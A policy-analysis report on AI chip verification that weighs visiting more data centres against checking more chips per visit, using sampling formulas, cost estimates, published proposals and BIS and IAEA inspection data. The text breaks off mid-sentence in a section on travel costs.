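# Splitting inspection effort between more AI facilities and deeper checks at each one

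## Declared chips, facilities and two-stage inspection

AI chips are the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export, and several researchers have proposed international agreements on AI that would make states account for the chips they hold. Under either arrangement, someone has to confirm that the chips are where their owners say they are, and the most direct way is to send inspectors. With a limited budget, inspectors can visit more facilities or check more chips at each one. Survey statisticians have long studied this kind of choice, but the people proposing chip inspections have mostly left it open.

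### From the declaration to the visit

An inspection starts from a declaration, in which the operator of a data centre lists its AI chips by serial number and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that needs no new hardware. States report which data centres house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is present. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar scheme in which inspectors match the identifiers on chips to the declared inventory.

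*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the visit step by step. Beforehand, the company sends in its inventory list, a map of the racks, the export licence and the logs that record the chips' arrival. On site, inspectors compare the number of chips with the declaration and read the serial numbers on a random sample. They should also test that the equipment works, because according to a 2026 US indictment, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replica servers, complete with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. Finally, the inspectors take photographs and write a report.

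Diversion means removing declared chips from the facility where they are supposed to be, but a chip may also be missing because it broke and was replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where technicians physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a stock of a million chips would need about 4,500 replacements a year. Unless the registry is kept up to date with repairs, inspectors will spend much of their time looking for chips that broke.

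Even a perfect check of the declared inventory would reveal nothing about undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones.

### Why inspectors take samples

In a common layout, eight chips share a server, a few servers fill a rack, and rows of racks fill a hall. Newer designs pack 72 chips into one rack. A facility with 5,000 chips in eight-chip servers has 625 servers, or about 156 racks at four servers per rack.

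An inspector can count racks and servers by walking down the aisles. Reading the number on an individual chip is slower, since the inspector generally has to take the server out of service and open it, or else trust what the operator's own software displays. If each chip took ten minutes, one inspector working eight-hour days would need more than a hundred days for this one building, and the operator would lose the use of each machine in turn. The proposals therefore don't require reading every chip. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, describes the standard visit as a check on the number of servers followed by a closer look at a few picked at random.

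In an invented example, an inspectorate has a declared inventory of one million chips, held in 200 facilities of 5,000 chips each, and 10,000 of the chips (1%) are missing. Visiting a facility costs $3,000 and checking a chip costs $50. Checking every chip once would therefore cost $50 million, plus $600,000 for the visits. These calculations are original to this report.

The example fixes how many chips are missing but not how the losses are spread across facilities. Every facility could have lost 50 chips, ten could have lost 1,000 each, or two could have lost everything they declared. Two quantities describe the pattern. The affected share P is the share of facilities with any chips missing, and the missing fraction f is the share of chips missing at an affected facility. If facilities are the same size, P times the average f is always 1% in this example: 100% × 1% in the first case, 5%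 × 20% in the second and 1% × 100% in the third.

### Choosing facilities, then chips

The simplest sample would draw serial numbers at random from the whole registry, regardless of facility. With 1% of chips missing, 300 draws would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Checking the 300 chips would cost $15,000, but they would be spread across about 155 of the 200 facilities, and visiting those facilities would cost about $465,000.

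Two-stage sampling is the usual method where travel is expensive. The inspectorate picks n of the N declared facilities (the breadth of the inspection), then checks m chips at each one (its depth). If each facility holds M chips and both picks are random, each chip has an (n/N) × (m/M) chance of being checked. The round costs n × ($3,000 + $50 × m).

A budget of $300,000 would pay for any of these rounds:

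| Breadth (facilities visited) | Depth (chips checked at each) | Chips checked in all | Facilities not visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 1,500 | 125 |
| 40 | 90 | 3,600 | 160 |
| 20 | 240 | 4,800 | 180 |

The deepest round checks more than three times as many chips as the broadest because much less of the money goes on travel, but it leaves 55 more facilities unvisited. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on how much missing chips cluster in a few facilities.

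An inspectorate may not be free to choose both how many facilities it inspects and how thoroughly it checks each one. Wasil and colleagues cite New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, as a precedent for data centres. A chip agreement with a similar quota would cap the number of facilities in advance, leaving the inspectorate to decide only the depth of each inspection.

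### Estimating a share and detecting a violation

The right split also depends on what the inspectorate wants to learn. If it wants to estimate the missing share, for instance to judge whether smuggling is growing from year to year, it needs a figure close to the truth. A good design then has a small variance, meaning that the estimate would change little if the inspectorate repeated the round many times.

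Alternatively, it may only want to know whether a violation of a certain size has occurred. The measure is then the detection probability, which is the chance that a round finds at least one missing chip when a violation of that size exists. The size must be stated because only a full count can rule out the loss of a single chip. The example uses a threshold of 10,000 chips, and a different threshold would require a different amount of work.

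A simple random sample of 300 chips can be enough to raise an alarm about missing chips but nearly useless for estimating how many are missing. It has a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips. If it turns up three missing chips, the best estimate of the missing share is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or from 2,000 to 29,000 missing chips.

Economising on travel can ruin both results. Suppose inspectors make the same 300 checks at just three facilities, 100 at each. If every facility has lost 1% of its chips, the detection probability stays at about 95%. If two facilities have lost everything and the other 198 nothing, the inspectors succeed only when they happen to pick one of those two, and the probability falls to 3%. The estimate fares no better: it would come out at zero in 97 rounds out of 100, and at 33% or more in the rest. (All of this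 assumes that a check never mistakes a replica for the real thing, which the Super Micro case puts in some doubt.)

### Facilities of unequal size

Real facilities vary much more in size than the 200 in the example. The supercomputing centre in the replacement study had about a thousand chips. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium holding, and argue that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres because several could be used together for a large training run. They put sites with more than 50,000 chips in a separate class, large enough that outsiders might find them without a declaration. The largest training sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

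If every facility had the same chance of a visit, and inspectors checked the same number of chips at each, a chip in a small facility would be far more likely to be checked than a chip in a giant one. Survey statisticians commonly correct for this in the first stage of sampling by picking facilities with probability proportional to size. A facility ten times as large is then ten times as likely to receive a visit, but each of its chips is a tenth as likely to be checked during that visit, so the two effects cancel. The very largest sites may receive a visit every time. Grunewald similarly proposes more frequent inspections at sites that hold more chips.

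### Practice in late 2026

No international agreement yet provides for inspections of this kind. In the summer of 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still treated AI agreements as something for the future. In November, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

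The nearest existing practice is the end-use check made by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Grunewald put the number of checks at about 1,500 a year. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* gives a newer figure of 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. These checks cover all kinds of controlled goods, and Grunewald thinks very few are likely to be routine checks on AI chips. Grunewald also notes that a single BIS officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Visiting each of the 200 facilities in the example once a year would equal more than a tenth of all the checks BIS now makes.

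BIS's capacity has been growing slowly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and BIS reports a large increase in enforcement staff during 2026. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to close the gap.

End-use checks are also targeted rather than random. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure: an analyst picks a high-risk export, an officer visits the recipient, and BIS rates the result favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete the check, unverified. The auditors found that analysts chose targets by inconsistent methods. One searched transactions that were 12 months old, another went back as far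 as five years, and none carried out a risk assessment.

Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 38 came back unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS had picked those exports on suspicion, so the 38 unfavourable results do not mean that the diversion rate was about 6%. Targeting checks this way may well help detect diversion when the suspicions are good, but it cannot be used to estimate the missing share.

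BIS mostly lacks the list of AI chips needed to draw a random sample. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data Center Validated End Users, a class of pre-approved operators, are an exception because they must keep such logs and report twice a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November. The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion and to data centres that sell substantial remote computing to Chinese companies, among others. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

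The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, could lead to inspections. It would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for verifying that nobody has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose. In November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was outstanding had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the package, which Congress had yet to pass. If Commerce chose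 audits, it would have to decide how many facilities to visit and how many chips to check at each, since the clause Rehman quotes sets neither number.

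## Proposals that sample chips and leave out the cost of visits

Several researchers have estimated how many chips an inspectorate would need to check. The main estimates date from 2023, and all of them assume that inspectors can draw chips at random from one large pool, regardless of location. On that assumption, a stock of a million chips may need only a few hundred checks, but the calculation leaves out the facilities and the cost of reaching them.

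### The formula for independent draws

Suppose M chips are missing from a stock of N. (Both letters count chips across the whole stock here, so N is not the number of facilities.) A chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − M/N. If the draws are independent, the probability that k of them all land on chips that are present is (1 − M/N)ᵏ. An inspectorate that wants a detection probability of p has to get this down to 1 − p, and solving for k gives the number of checks:

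k = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald applied the formula in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They took a stock of one million exported chips, their estimate at the time, and calculated how many checks would give 90% confidence that no more than 10,000 were missing. They chose 10,000 because it was roughly the size of a large training cluster. With M/N at 1%, 229 checks are needed. Maintaining that confidence in every six-month period takes about 460 checks a year, or roughly one chip in every 2,000.

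The 90% "confidence" is a detection probability. After a clean round, the probability that nothing large is missing also depends on how likely a large diversion was to begin with.

For small losses, the formula gives about 2.3 × N/M checks for a 90% detection probability and 3.0 × N/M for 95%. Raising the probability from 90% to 95% therefore takes only about 30% more checks, but halving M doubles the number of checks. This matters for CNAS, which would ideally hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Detecting the loss of 1,000 chips in a million with 90% probability would take about 2,300 checks, and detecting the loss of 100 would take about 23,000.

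Independent draws can also pick the same chip twice, which no real inspectorate would do. Sampling without repeats does slightly better, but the difference is negligible when sampling 229 chips out of a million.

### Smaller violations and larger stocks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a more elaborate version of the formula to detect forbidden training runs rather than missing chips. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, and inspectors look for these snapshots on a random sample of chips. M becomes the number of chips used in the run, which is the run's total computation divided by the computation one chip can do during the run.

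Shavit then multiplies M/N by the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one snapshot. This chance is 1 − e^(−fT), where f is the number of snapshots per day and T is the length of the monitoring period in days. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, it is 95%. The factor works like check sensitivity, because inspectors who draw a participating chip would still find no snapshot on it one time in twenty.

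Shavit assumed a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. That is more than 2% of the stock each year, compared with 0.05% in the CNAS calculation. The share is higher because the violation is smaller, needing only about 1,300 of these chips for a month, and because the deadline is one month instead of six. At 1,000 checks per inspector a year, Shavit estimated that this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

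*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) multiplied the simple formula by the number of rounds inspectors must do each year. Baker assumed a deliberately enormous stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 of them, which gave 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. The comparison was again with the IAEA, which by Baker's rough estimate examines about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories and verifies 25,000 seals.

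Baker also compared the number of large data centres, estimated at the time at between 100 and 1,000, with the about 2,900 field inspections the IAEA was making each year. But Baker never combined chip checks and site visits in one budget. Under Baker's proposal, inspections take place at facilities, where inspectors name a random set of the serial numbers the operator has declared there and the operator has to produce those chips. To stop operators from claiming that the chips have just left, Baker suggests requiring facilities to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives.

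With a stock as large as Baker's, leaving out the cost of visits may do little harm. If 1,000 facilities held all 2.5 billion chips, even the lower figure of 58,000 random draws would select an average of 58 chips per facility, which inspectors could check in one visit to each. The omission becomes a problem when there are about as many facilities as checks.

### Where the 229 chips are

CNAS did not work out where the 229 chips in its sample would be. In the example of one million chips spread evenly over 200 facilities, the chance that a given facility has none of the 229 is (199/200)²²⁹, or about 32%. Inspectors would have to visit about 68% of the facilities, or 137, and at most of them they would check only one or two chips. At $3,000 per visit and $50 per check, the visits would cost $411,000 and the checks $11,450, so a formula that counts only checks leaves out 97% of the total cost.

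Spreading the draws over the year makes this worse. CNAS would have BIS select new serial numbers every two weeks. At 460 checks a year that is about 18 chips at a time, spread over about 17 facilities, so almost every chip would need its own trip. The inspectorate would make about 440 visits a year, compared with about 270 if it drew the chips in two half-yearly rounds. (CNAS expected that owners might mail the chips in, which would avoid the trips altogether.)

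Shavit touches on the problem in a single remark: sending an inspector may be cost-effective if a facility holds several of the sampled chips. The obvious economy is to make sure that it does. If inspectors check ten chips at each of 23 randomly chosen facilities, they still make 230 checks, and the round costs $80,500 instead of about $422,000. But the draws are no longer independent, and the detection probability now depends on how the 10,000 missing chips are spread:

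| Where the 10,000 chips are missing from | 229 chips drawn from the whole registry | 10 chips at each of 23 facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from every facility | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 from each of ten facilities | 90% | 67% |
| All 5,000 from each of two facilities | 90% | 22% |

In the bottom row, the first check at an emptied facility reveals the violation and the other nine add nothing. The inspectorate therefore detects the violation only if its 23 visits include at least one of the two emptied facilities, and the chance of that is 1 − (177/200 × 176/199), or about 22%. Anyone who put 230 checks into the formula would still get 90%. Diverted chips are probably clustered, since smugglers often deal in large orders, so this error would usually make the inspectorate overconfident.

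### Making the chips travel

An inspectorate can still draw each chip independently, without travelling, if owners send the chips in. Grunewald and Aird (*AI chip smuggling into China*, 2023) suggested that a registry of exported chips would make a mail-in programme possible, and CNAS worked out the details later that month. Under its proposal, BIS would draw serial numbers from the registry and tell the owners to send those chips at short notice to a nearby office of the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm. Staff there would check the serial number, look for tampering, use the package receipt to see where the parcel came from, and return the chip within a day or two.

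Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours for random return requests, which would require selected chips to be brought to a US office, embassy or consulate. The scheme depends on the deadline because a chip already smuggled into China would be hard to bring back in time. Shavit proposes a similar scheme for international agreements, with chips sent to a neutral inspection site. Operators who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres might prefer this arrangement, and they could remove sensitive parts such as storage before sending the hardware.

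CNAS put the running cost at $200 per chip. It itemised $150 of that, with $50 each for shipping, shipping a replacement and staff time. Return postage may account for the rest. Three central staff and one person in each of 30 offices would cost $9.9 million a year, and cameras, scanners and a reserve of 100 replacement chips would bring the fixed costs to $10.8 million. At 500 checks a year, the average cost per chip would be almost $22,000, several times the cost of a visit in the example. At the programme's full capacity of 30,000 checks, it would fall to about $560.

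Return requests replace a cost per visit with a large overhead, so they make most sense for an inspectorate that needs many checks. CNAS planned for a much larger future stock of chips, and thought a pilot using existing BIS staff might cost less than $1 million.

The burden on owners looks modest but somewhat heavier than it did in 2023. CNAS guessed that about 5% of AI chips fail each year, so a data centre would already be replacing 100 of every 2,000, and removing one more for inspection would hardly matter. At the newer replacement rate of 0.45%, it would be replacing only nine, and removing one more would add about 11%. Avellar and Grunewald still think that data centres could handle this easily, especially if BIS lent them a chip while the original was away.

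There are more serious weaknesses:

- A chip that arrives on time was probably in the right country, but it need not have been in the declared building. This may be good enough for export controls. An agreement that limits what each facility may hold would need more, and the package receipt is thin evidence.
- The owner could move a serial number from a diverted chip to another one, or send in a replica. Avellar and Grunewald would train staff to recognise both tricks, and each office would also need secure storage.
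- Nobody sees the rest of the facility. An inspector who came to check one chip in an emptied data hall would notice the empty racks, while a return request would reveal only that one chip had failed to arrive.
- The scheme can't start without a registry. If the registry were a year behind on repairs, about one in a sample of 229 chips would be gone for innocent reasons. The loss of 10,000 chips in a million would account for only two or three.

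A missing parcel therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove diversion. CNAS proposes investigating the chip's owner, checking the facility or temporarily barring the owner from further purchases. Avellar and Grunewald would also send someone to the site if necessary, so return requests reduce travel but don't eliminate it.

### From counting chips to counting visits

Later estimates of smuggling far exceeded the threshold CNAS had used. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. They extrapolated this median from reported cases, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, they had expected that year's total to be in the hundreds or perhaps low thousands.

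If 140,000 chips were missing from a stock of ten million and the registry listed them, 229 random draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one. So a small sample would have been enough to show that something was badly wrong.

Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations in 2025, none of which calls for random chip inspections. They would have companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands, and would have chipmakers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. Avellar and Grunewald describe a version in which a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. They estimate that it would cost under $1 million to develop and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run.

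This method could cover every chip that is switched on and connected, without anyone travelling. It would miss chips in transit or in storage, and a capable adversary might distort the response times. Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a first check and keep on-site inspections for high-risk exports and cases where something looks wrong.

The auditor proposal that Onni Aarne and Grunewald published in March 2026 brings back routine visits. Importers of AI chips would have to hire a private audit firm, accredited by BIS, that would be responsible for detecting diversion. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips, with more frequent visits to larger sites, would give a 95% probability of detecting "a random chip's diversion" within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the purchase price, which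 implies slightly under $3,000 per inspection. They consider this cost an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods.

These inspections are visits to facilities, so their number is not comparable with the 460 chips a year in the CNAS scheme. Grunewald's summary of the proposal does not give the facility sizes behind the estimate, so the calculation here works backwards from it. Seventy inspections a month make 420 in six months. If auditors choose each site at random, with probability proportional to its size, a facility holding 5,000 chips out of a million has an 88% chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.995⁴²⁰). For the chance to reach 95%, each facility would need to hold about 7,100 chips. The estimate therefore fits a stock spread over about 140 equal facilities per million chips, or some mixture of larger and smaller ones.

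Auditors could do better by spreading their visits evenly, since 420 inspections are enough to visit each of the 200 facilities in the example twice. But operators could then more easily guess when their turn was coming.

Inspectors can visit the right facility and still miss the diversion. If 1,000 chips were missing, along with the 125 servers that held them, the server count in Aarne and Grunewald's standard visit should reveal it. But if the operator had replaced 50 of the facility's 5,000 chips with replicas, the server count would be unchanged, and a close look at ten random chips would include a replica only about 10% of the time. The 95% presumably applies to diversions that a visit would reveal.

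Aarne and Grunewald let auditors decide how many chips to examine, subject to an audit plan that BIS approves. An auditing firm that competes on price has a reason to examine as few as BIS will accept, so BIS would probably need to set a minimum sample size in those plans.

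## What a facility visit costs and what each chip check costs

In the running example, a visit costs $3,000 and a check costs $50. Both prices come from published estimates for AI chips, but the visit price assumes a private auditor and the check price assumes that the chip arrives by post.

If c₁ is the cost of one visit and c₂ the cost of one check, a round that visits n facilities and checks m chips at each costs

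C = n·c₁ + n·m·c₂

*Optimal Sample Allocation Under Unequal Costs in Cluster-Randomized Trials* gives the same function for experiments in schools, where recruiting another classroom costs far more than testing another pupil in a classroom already taking part. For chips, c₁ is what the inspectorate pays to visit a facility, however many chips it checks there, and c₂ is what it pays to check each additional chip. Neither includes the registry, the head office or staff training, which reduce the money available for inspections but don't affect how best to divide it.

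The two costs affect the best number of chips to check at each facility only through their ratio, r = c₁/c₂, the cost of a visit divided by the cost of a check. In the school framework, that number grows with the square root of r if the degree of clustering stays the same. If visits became four times as expensive relative to checks, inspectors should check twice as many chips at each facility. A rough value of r is therefore good enough for most purposes, which helps because there is little evidence about it.

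### The cost of a visit

The $3,000 per inspection comes from the auditor proposal that Grunewald summarises, in which 840 inspections a year cost about $2.5 million. We can check this against CNAS's estimate that the full cost of a government employee is about $300,000 a year, or about $1,360 per working day, assuming 220 working days a year. At that rate, $2.5 million would employ about eight people, and each would have to make about 100 inspections a year, or one every 2.2 working days.

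$3,000 covers about two days of one person's time and almost no travel. That is plausible for an auditor who lives within driving distance of the data centre, but not for a team that flies in. The table breaks down the cost of both kinds of visit. Its day rate is derived from the CNAS figure, but the numbers of days and the fares are assumptions for this example.

| Item | One local auditor | Two inspectors who fly in |
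|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents, writing the report | ¾ day, $1,020 | 2 days, $2,720 |
| Arranging access and security clearance | 1 hour, $170 | 1 day, $1,360 |
| Travelling | 2 hours, $340 | 2 days, $2,720 |
| Time on site | 1 day, $1,360 | 2 days, $2,720 |
| Fares and hotels | $100 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **about $3,000** | **about $11,500** |

Aarne and Grunewald call their figure an upper bound, which may be right for private firms with local staff. BIS has few officers for the area they cover, so it would probably pay closer to the amount in the right-hand column. The $3,000 also appears to include a closer look at a few servers, so adding $50 for every check counts some work twice. With ten checks per visit, the overlap is at most $500.

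Access is the hardest cost to estimate. A treaty would presumably settle the right of entry once, so the cost of negotiating it would not depend on the number of visits. Each visit would still involve visas, notifications and occasional disputes over entry. The single day in the table assumes that host states cooperate.

Nuclear inspections take longer. According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on more than 3,000 verification activities in 2023, or between four and five days each. At $1,360 a day, each activity would cost about $6,400 before fares. The number of activities has hardly changed since. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 at over 1,300 sites for 2024, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives nearly 3,000 for 2025.

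Some inspections are much larger than average. According to an IAEA publication quoted by Baker, a full physical inventory at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days. That is as many as 140 inspector-days, or $190,000 at the same rate. But nuclear inspectors have to account for powders, pellets and scrap as well as countable items. AI chips are nearly identical, numbered objects, so a chip inspection should usually be shorter.

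Dividing the IAEA's whole budget by its number of inspections is almost useless for estimating c₁, because making one fewer visit would save little of that budget. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China together account for 45% of the annual budget, roughly $250 million. If the $250 million is their share, the total is about $555 million, or $185,000 per verification. The budget also pays for nuclear safety work and, within safeguards, for almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 2,800 satellite images a year.

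### Cheaper substitutes for a visit

A video inspection removes the need for travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists video walkthroughs directed by an auditor among its cheaper options. If the auditor needed only a day in total, c₁ would fall to about $1,400 and r to about 28, so the best plan would include more facilities and check fewer chips at each. However, an operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video.

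*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rejects video and mail-in inspections as less robust than physical visits. It also finds physical visits less cost-effective than measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed co-author Jacob Feldgoise about the comparison. The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method.

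That is a strong argument against relying on visits alone, but it has less bearing on r, because a method can be expensive overall whether the money goes on travel or on opening servers. CSET would keep physical inspections for investigating leads. These visits would come up one at a time, often at short notice, so each would probably cost more than a routine inspection in the auditor proposal.

### The cost of a check

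CNAS allowed $50 of staff time for each mailed-in chip and expected the inspection itself to take under ten minutes. At $1,360 for an eight-hour day, ten minutes of staff time costs about $28, and $50 buys about 18 minutes. CNAS meant the rest of the $50 to cover the extra burden on local offices.

In the mail-in scheme, the owner has already found the chip, shut down the server and removed the chip. On site, the inspector has to walk to the right rack and wait while a technician does at least part of this. A check could take eighteen minutes if the technician works ahead and has the next server open by the time the inspector arrives. If the inspector has to wait each time, a check could easily take most of an hour and cost about $150.

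The $50 is for checking a chip in an unopened server. Once the server is open, its other chips cost little extra to read. Reading a serial number from the operator's software would also be much cheaper and might take a minute or two, but it is weaker evidence.

The closest nuclear equivalent to a chip check is probably a seal check, since both involve finding a particular object and confirming its identity and condition. The Xinhua figures include more than 24,000 seals verified in 2025, an average of about eight per field verification. Nuclear inspectors also take measurements and samples, so this average doesn't show how many chips an inspector could check in a day.

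Shavit assumes that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year, each check would cost $300, including travel. An inspector who made 100 visits a year would check ten chips per visit. At the running example's prices, a visit with ten checks costs $3,500, or $350 per chip. The two figures are fairly close, but neither is based on records of actual chip inspections.

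### What the operator pays

The costs so far are only the inspectorate's. The operator also has to vet the inspector beforehand, provide an escort, and assemble the inventory, rack map and delivery logs. If this takes three staff days at the same rate, a visit costs the operator about $4,100, which is more than it costs a local auditor.

Each check takes technician time and interrupts the operator's computing. The value of the lost computing depends on the price of a chip and on how many chips have to stop. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each and notes that demand still exceeds supply, so an idle chip usually means lost work. The auditor proposal implies a price of about $50,000 per chip, since $2.5 million is 0.005% of the purchase value of a million chips. Spread over five years, the write-off period CNAS used, that is about $27 per chip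 per day. This is a low estimate of the loss, because a rental price would be higher to cover electricity, buildings and profit.

Taking one eight-chip server out of use for four hours costs the operator about $37 in idle chips. Half an hour of a technician's time adds $85, for a total of about $120 per check. Baker instead assumed that each check would put 100 chips out of use for a day. The idle chips would then cost $2,740, more than fifty times what the inspectorate pays for the check.

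Baker deliberately chose a pessimistic number to test whether the total loss would still be tolerable, and it was. In that calculation, only about 0.023% of chips would need checking each year, so the loss came to 0.006% of all chip time. For comparison, Baker estimated that inspections of nuclear power plants cost about 0.002% of gross world product, assuming each plant loses two days a year. Although the pessimistic assumption does little to the world total, it can make a large difference to a single facility.

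The three rounds below each cost the inspectorate $300,000. Their cost to operators varies a good deal.

| Round | Operators' cost if one server stops for four hours | Operators' cost if 100 chips stop for a day |
|---|---|---|
| 75 facilities, 20 checks at each | $490,000 | $4.5 million |
| 40 facilities, 90 checks at each | $600,000 | $10.3 million |
| 20 facilities, 240 checks at each | $660,000 | $13.6 million |

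Operators as a group would prefer the broad round under both assumptions, but they would gain little from it under the milder one. Under Baker's assumption, a 5,000-chip facility would lose almost five full days of computing to 240 checks. One inspector would need longer than that to make the checks, so the facility would be nearly shut down for much of the inspection, as nuclear facilities often are during an inventory.

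Counting both sides' costs also changes the ratio r. With the four-hour stop, a visit costs about $7,100 and a check about $170, so r falls from 60 to 41, and a best depth of 40 chips would fall to 33. With Baker's assumption, r would be 2.5 and the best depth would fall from 40 to eight. Counting the operator's costs therefore matters little if technicians can swap servers quickly, but a great deal if they can't.

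How inspection effort is split in practice depends on who is paying. An agency with its own budget has little reason to save the operator's time unless a law or treaty requires it to. Baker found that nuclear negotiators came under pressure to limit disruption and expense, so a treaty might well cap the number of servers inspectors can open. Under the auditor proposal, an importer that also runs the data centre bears the cost of both the inspection and the interruption, so it will prefer an auditor who keeps the total low.

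The cost of interruptions doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of checks. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and removing one server can stop the rest until a spare takes over. Stopping 5,000 chips for ten minutes costs about $950. If inspectors name the servers they want to check one by one, the operator might lose that amount each time. If they hand over the whole list at the start, the operator can pause the run once, and most of the loss becomes a cost of the visit rather than of each check.

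### Paying by the day

Inspectors are paid by the day, so the cost of a visit does not rise by $50 with each check, as it would under a linear cost function. Suppose an inspector spends two hours of an eight-hour day getting in, reviewing documents and counting servers. The remaining six hours are enough for 20 checks at 18 minutes each. Stopping after five would save the inspectorate almost nothing, because it has already paid for the day.

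The twenty-first check requires another day, which costs about $1,500 with a hotel and allows 26 more checks. For the same three depths, the two ways of charging compare as follows:

| Chips checked at a facility | Cost on the straight line | Cost by the day | Facilities covered by $300,000, by the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4,000 | $3,000 | 100 instead of 75 |
| 90 | $7,500 | $7,500 | 40, as before |
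| 240 | $15,000 | $16,500 | 18 instead of 20 |

The straight line approximates costs well for long inspections but poorly for short ones, overstating the cost of a one-day visit by a third. If the formula gives a best depth of 14 or 17 checks, an inspectorate should therefore round up to 20 and fill the day. If it gives 23, the inspectorate should probably round down to 20, because the last three checks would cost $500 each.

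Permanent staff create a larger step in cost of the same kind. An agency pays its inspectors all year whether or not they travel, so until their calendars are full, an extra visit costs little more than the fare. After that, the agency has to hire another inspector for $300,000. In the short run, it has a fixed number of inspector-days to divide between visits and checks. A local visit takes about two inspector-days and a check takes 18 minutes. The ratio is again about 60 because nearly all of the cost is time.

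### Sharing a trip

Flying to a country to visit one data centre is wasteful if there are two more in the same city. *Optimal Sample Allocation* gives a three-level version of the cost function that can handle this case. With K trips, J facilities on each trip and m chips at each facility, and with c₃ as the cost of a trip, the total becomes

C = K·(c₃ + J·c₁ + J·m·c₂)

Here c₁ no longer includes travel. Travel time and fares for the two inspectors who fly in come to about $4,700 per trip, and the rest of each visit costs $6,800. A trip to one facility therefore costs $11,500, while a trip to three costs about $8,400 per facility, plus a few more hotel nights. Visiting three facilities per trip lowers the ratio of visit cost to check cost from 230 to about 170.

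Classical survey texts often deal with travel differently, by adding a term that grows with the square root of the number of places visited. The reason is geometric. If an inspector tours n facilities scattered over a fixed area, quadrupling n roughly halves the distance from each facility to the next. The inspector makes four times as many hops of half the length, so the whole tour is only about twice as long. With t as a constant that depends on the area and the price of travel, the cost function is

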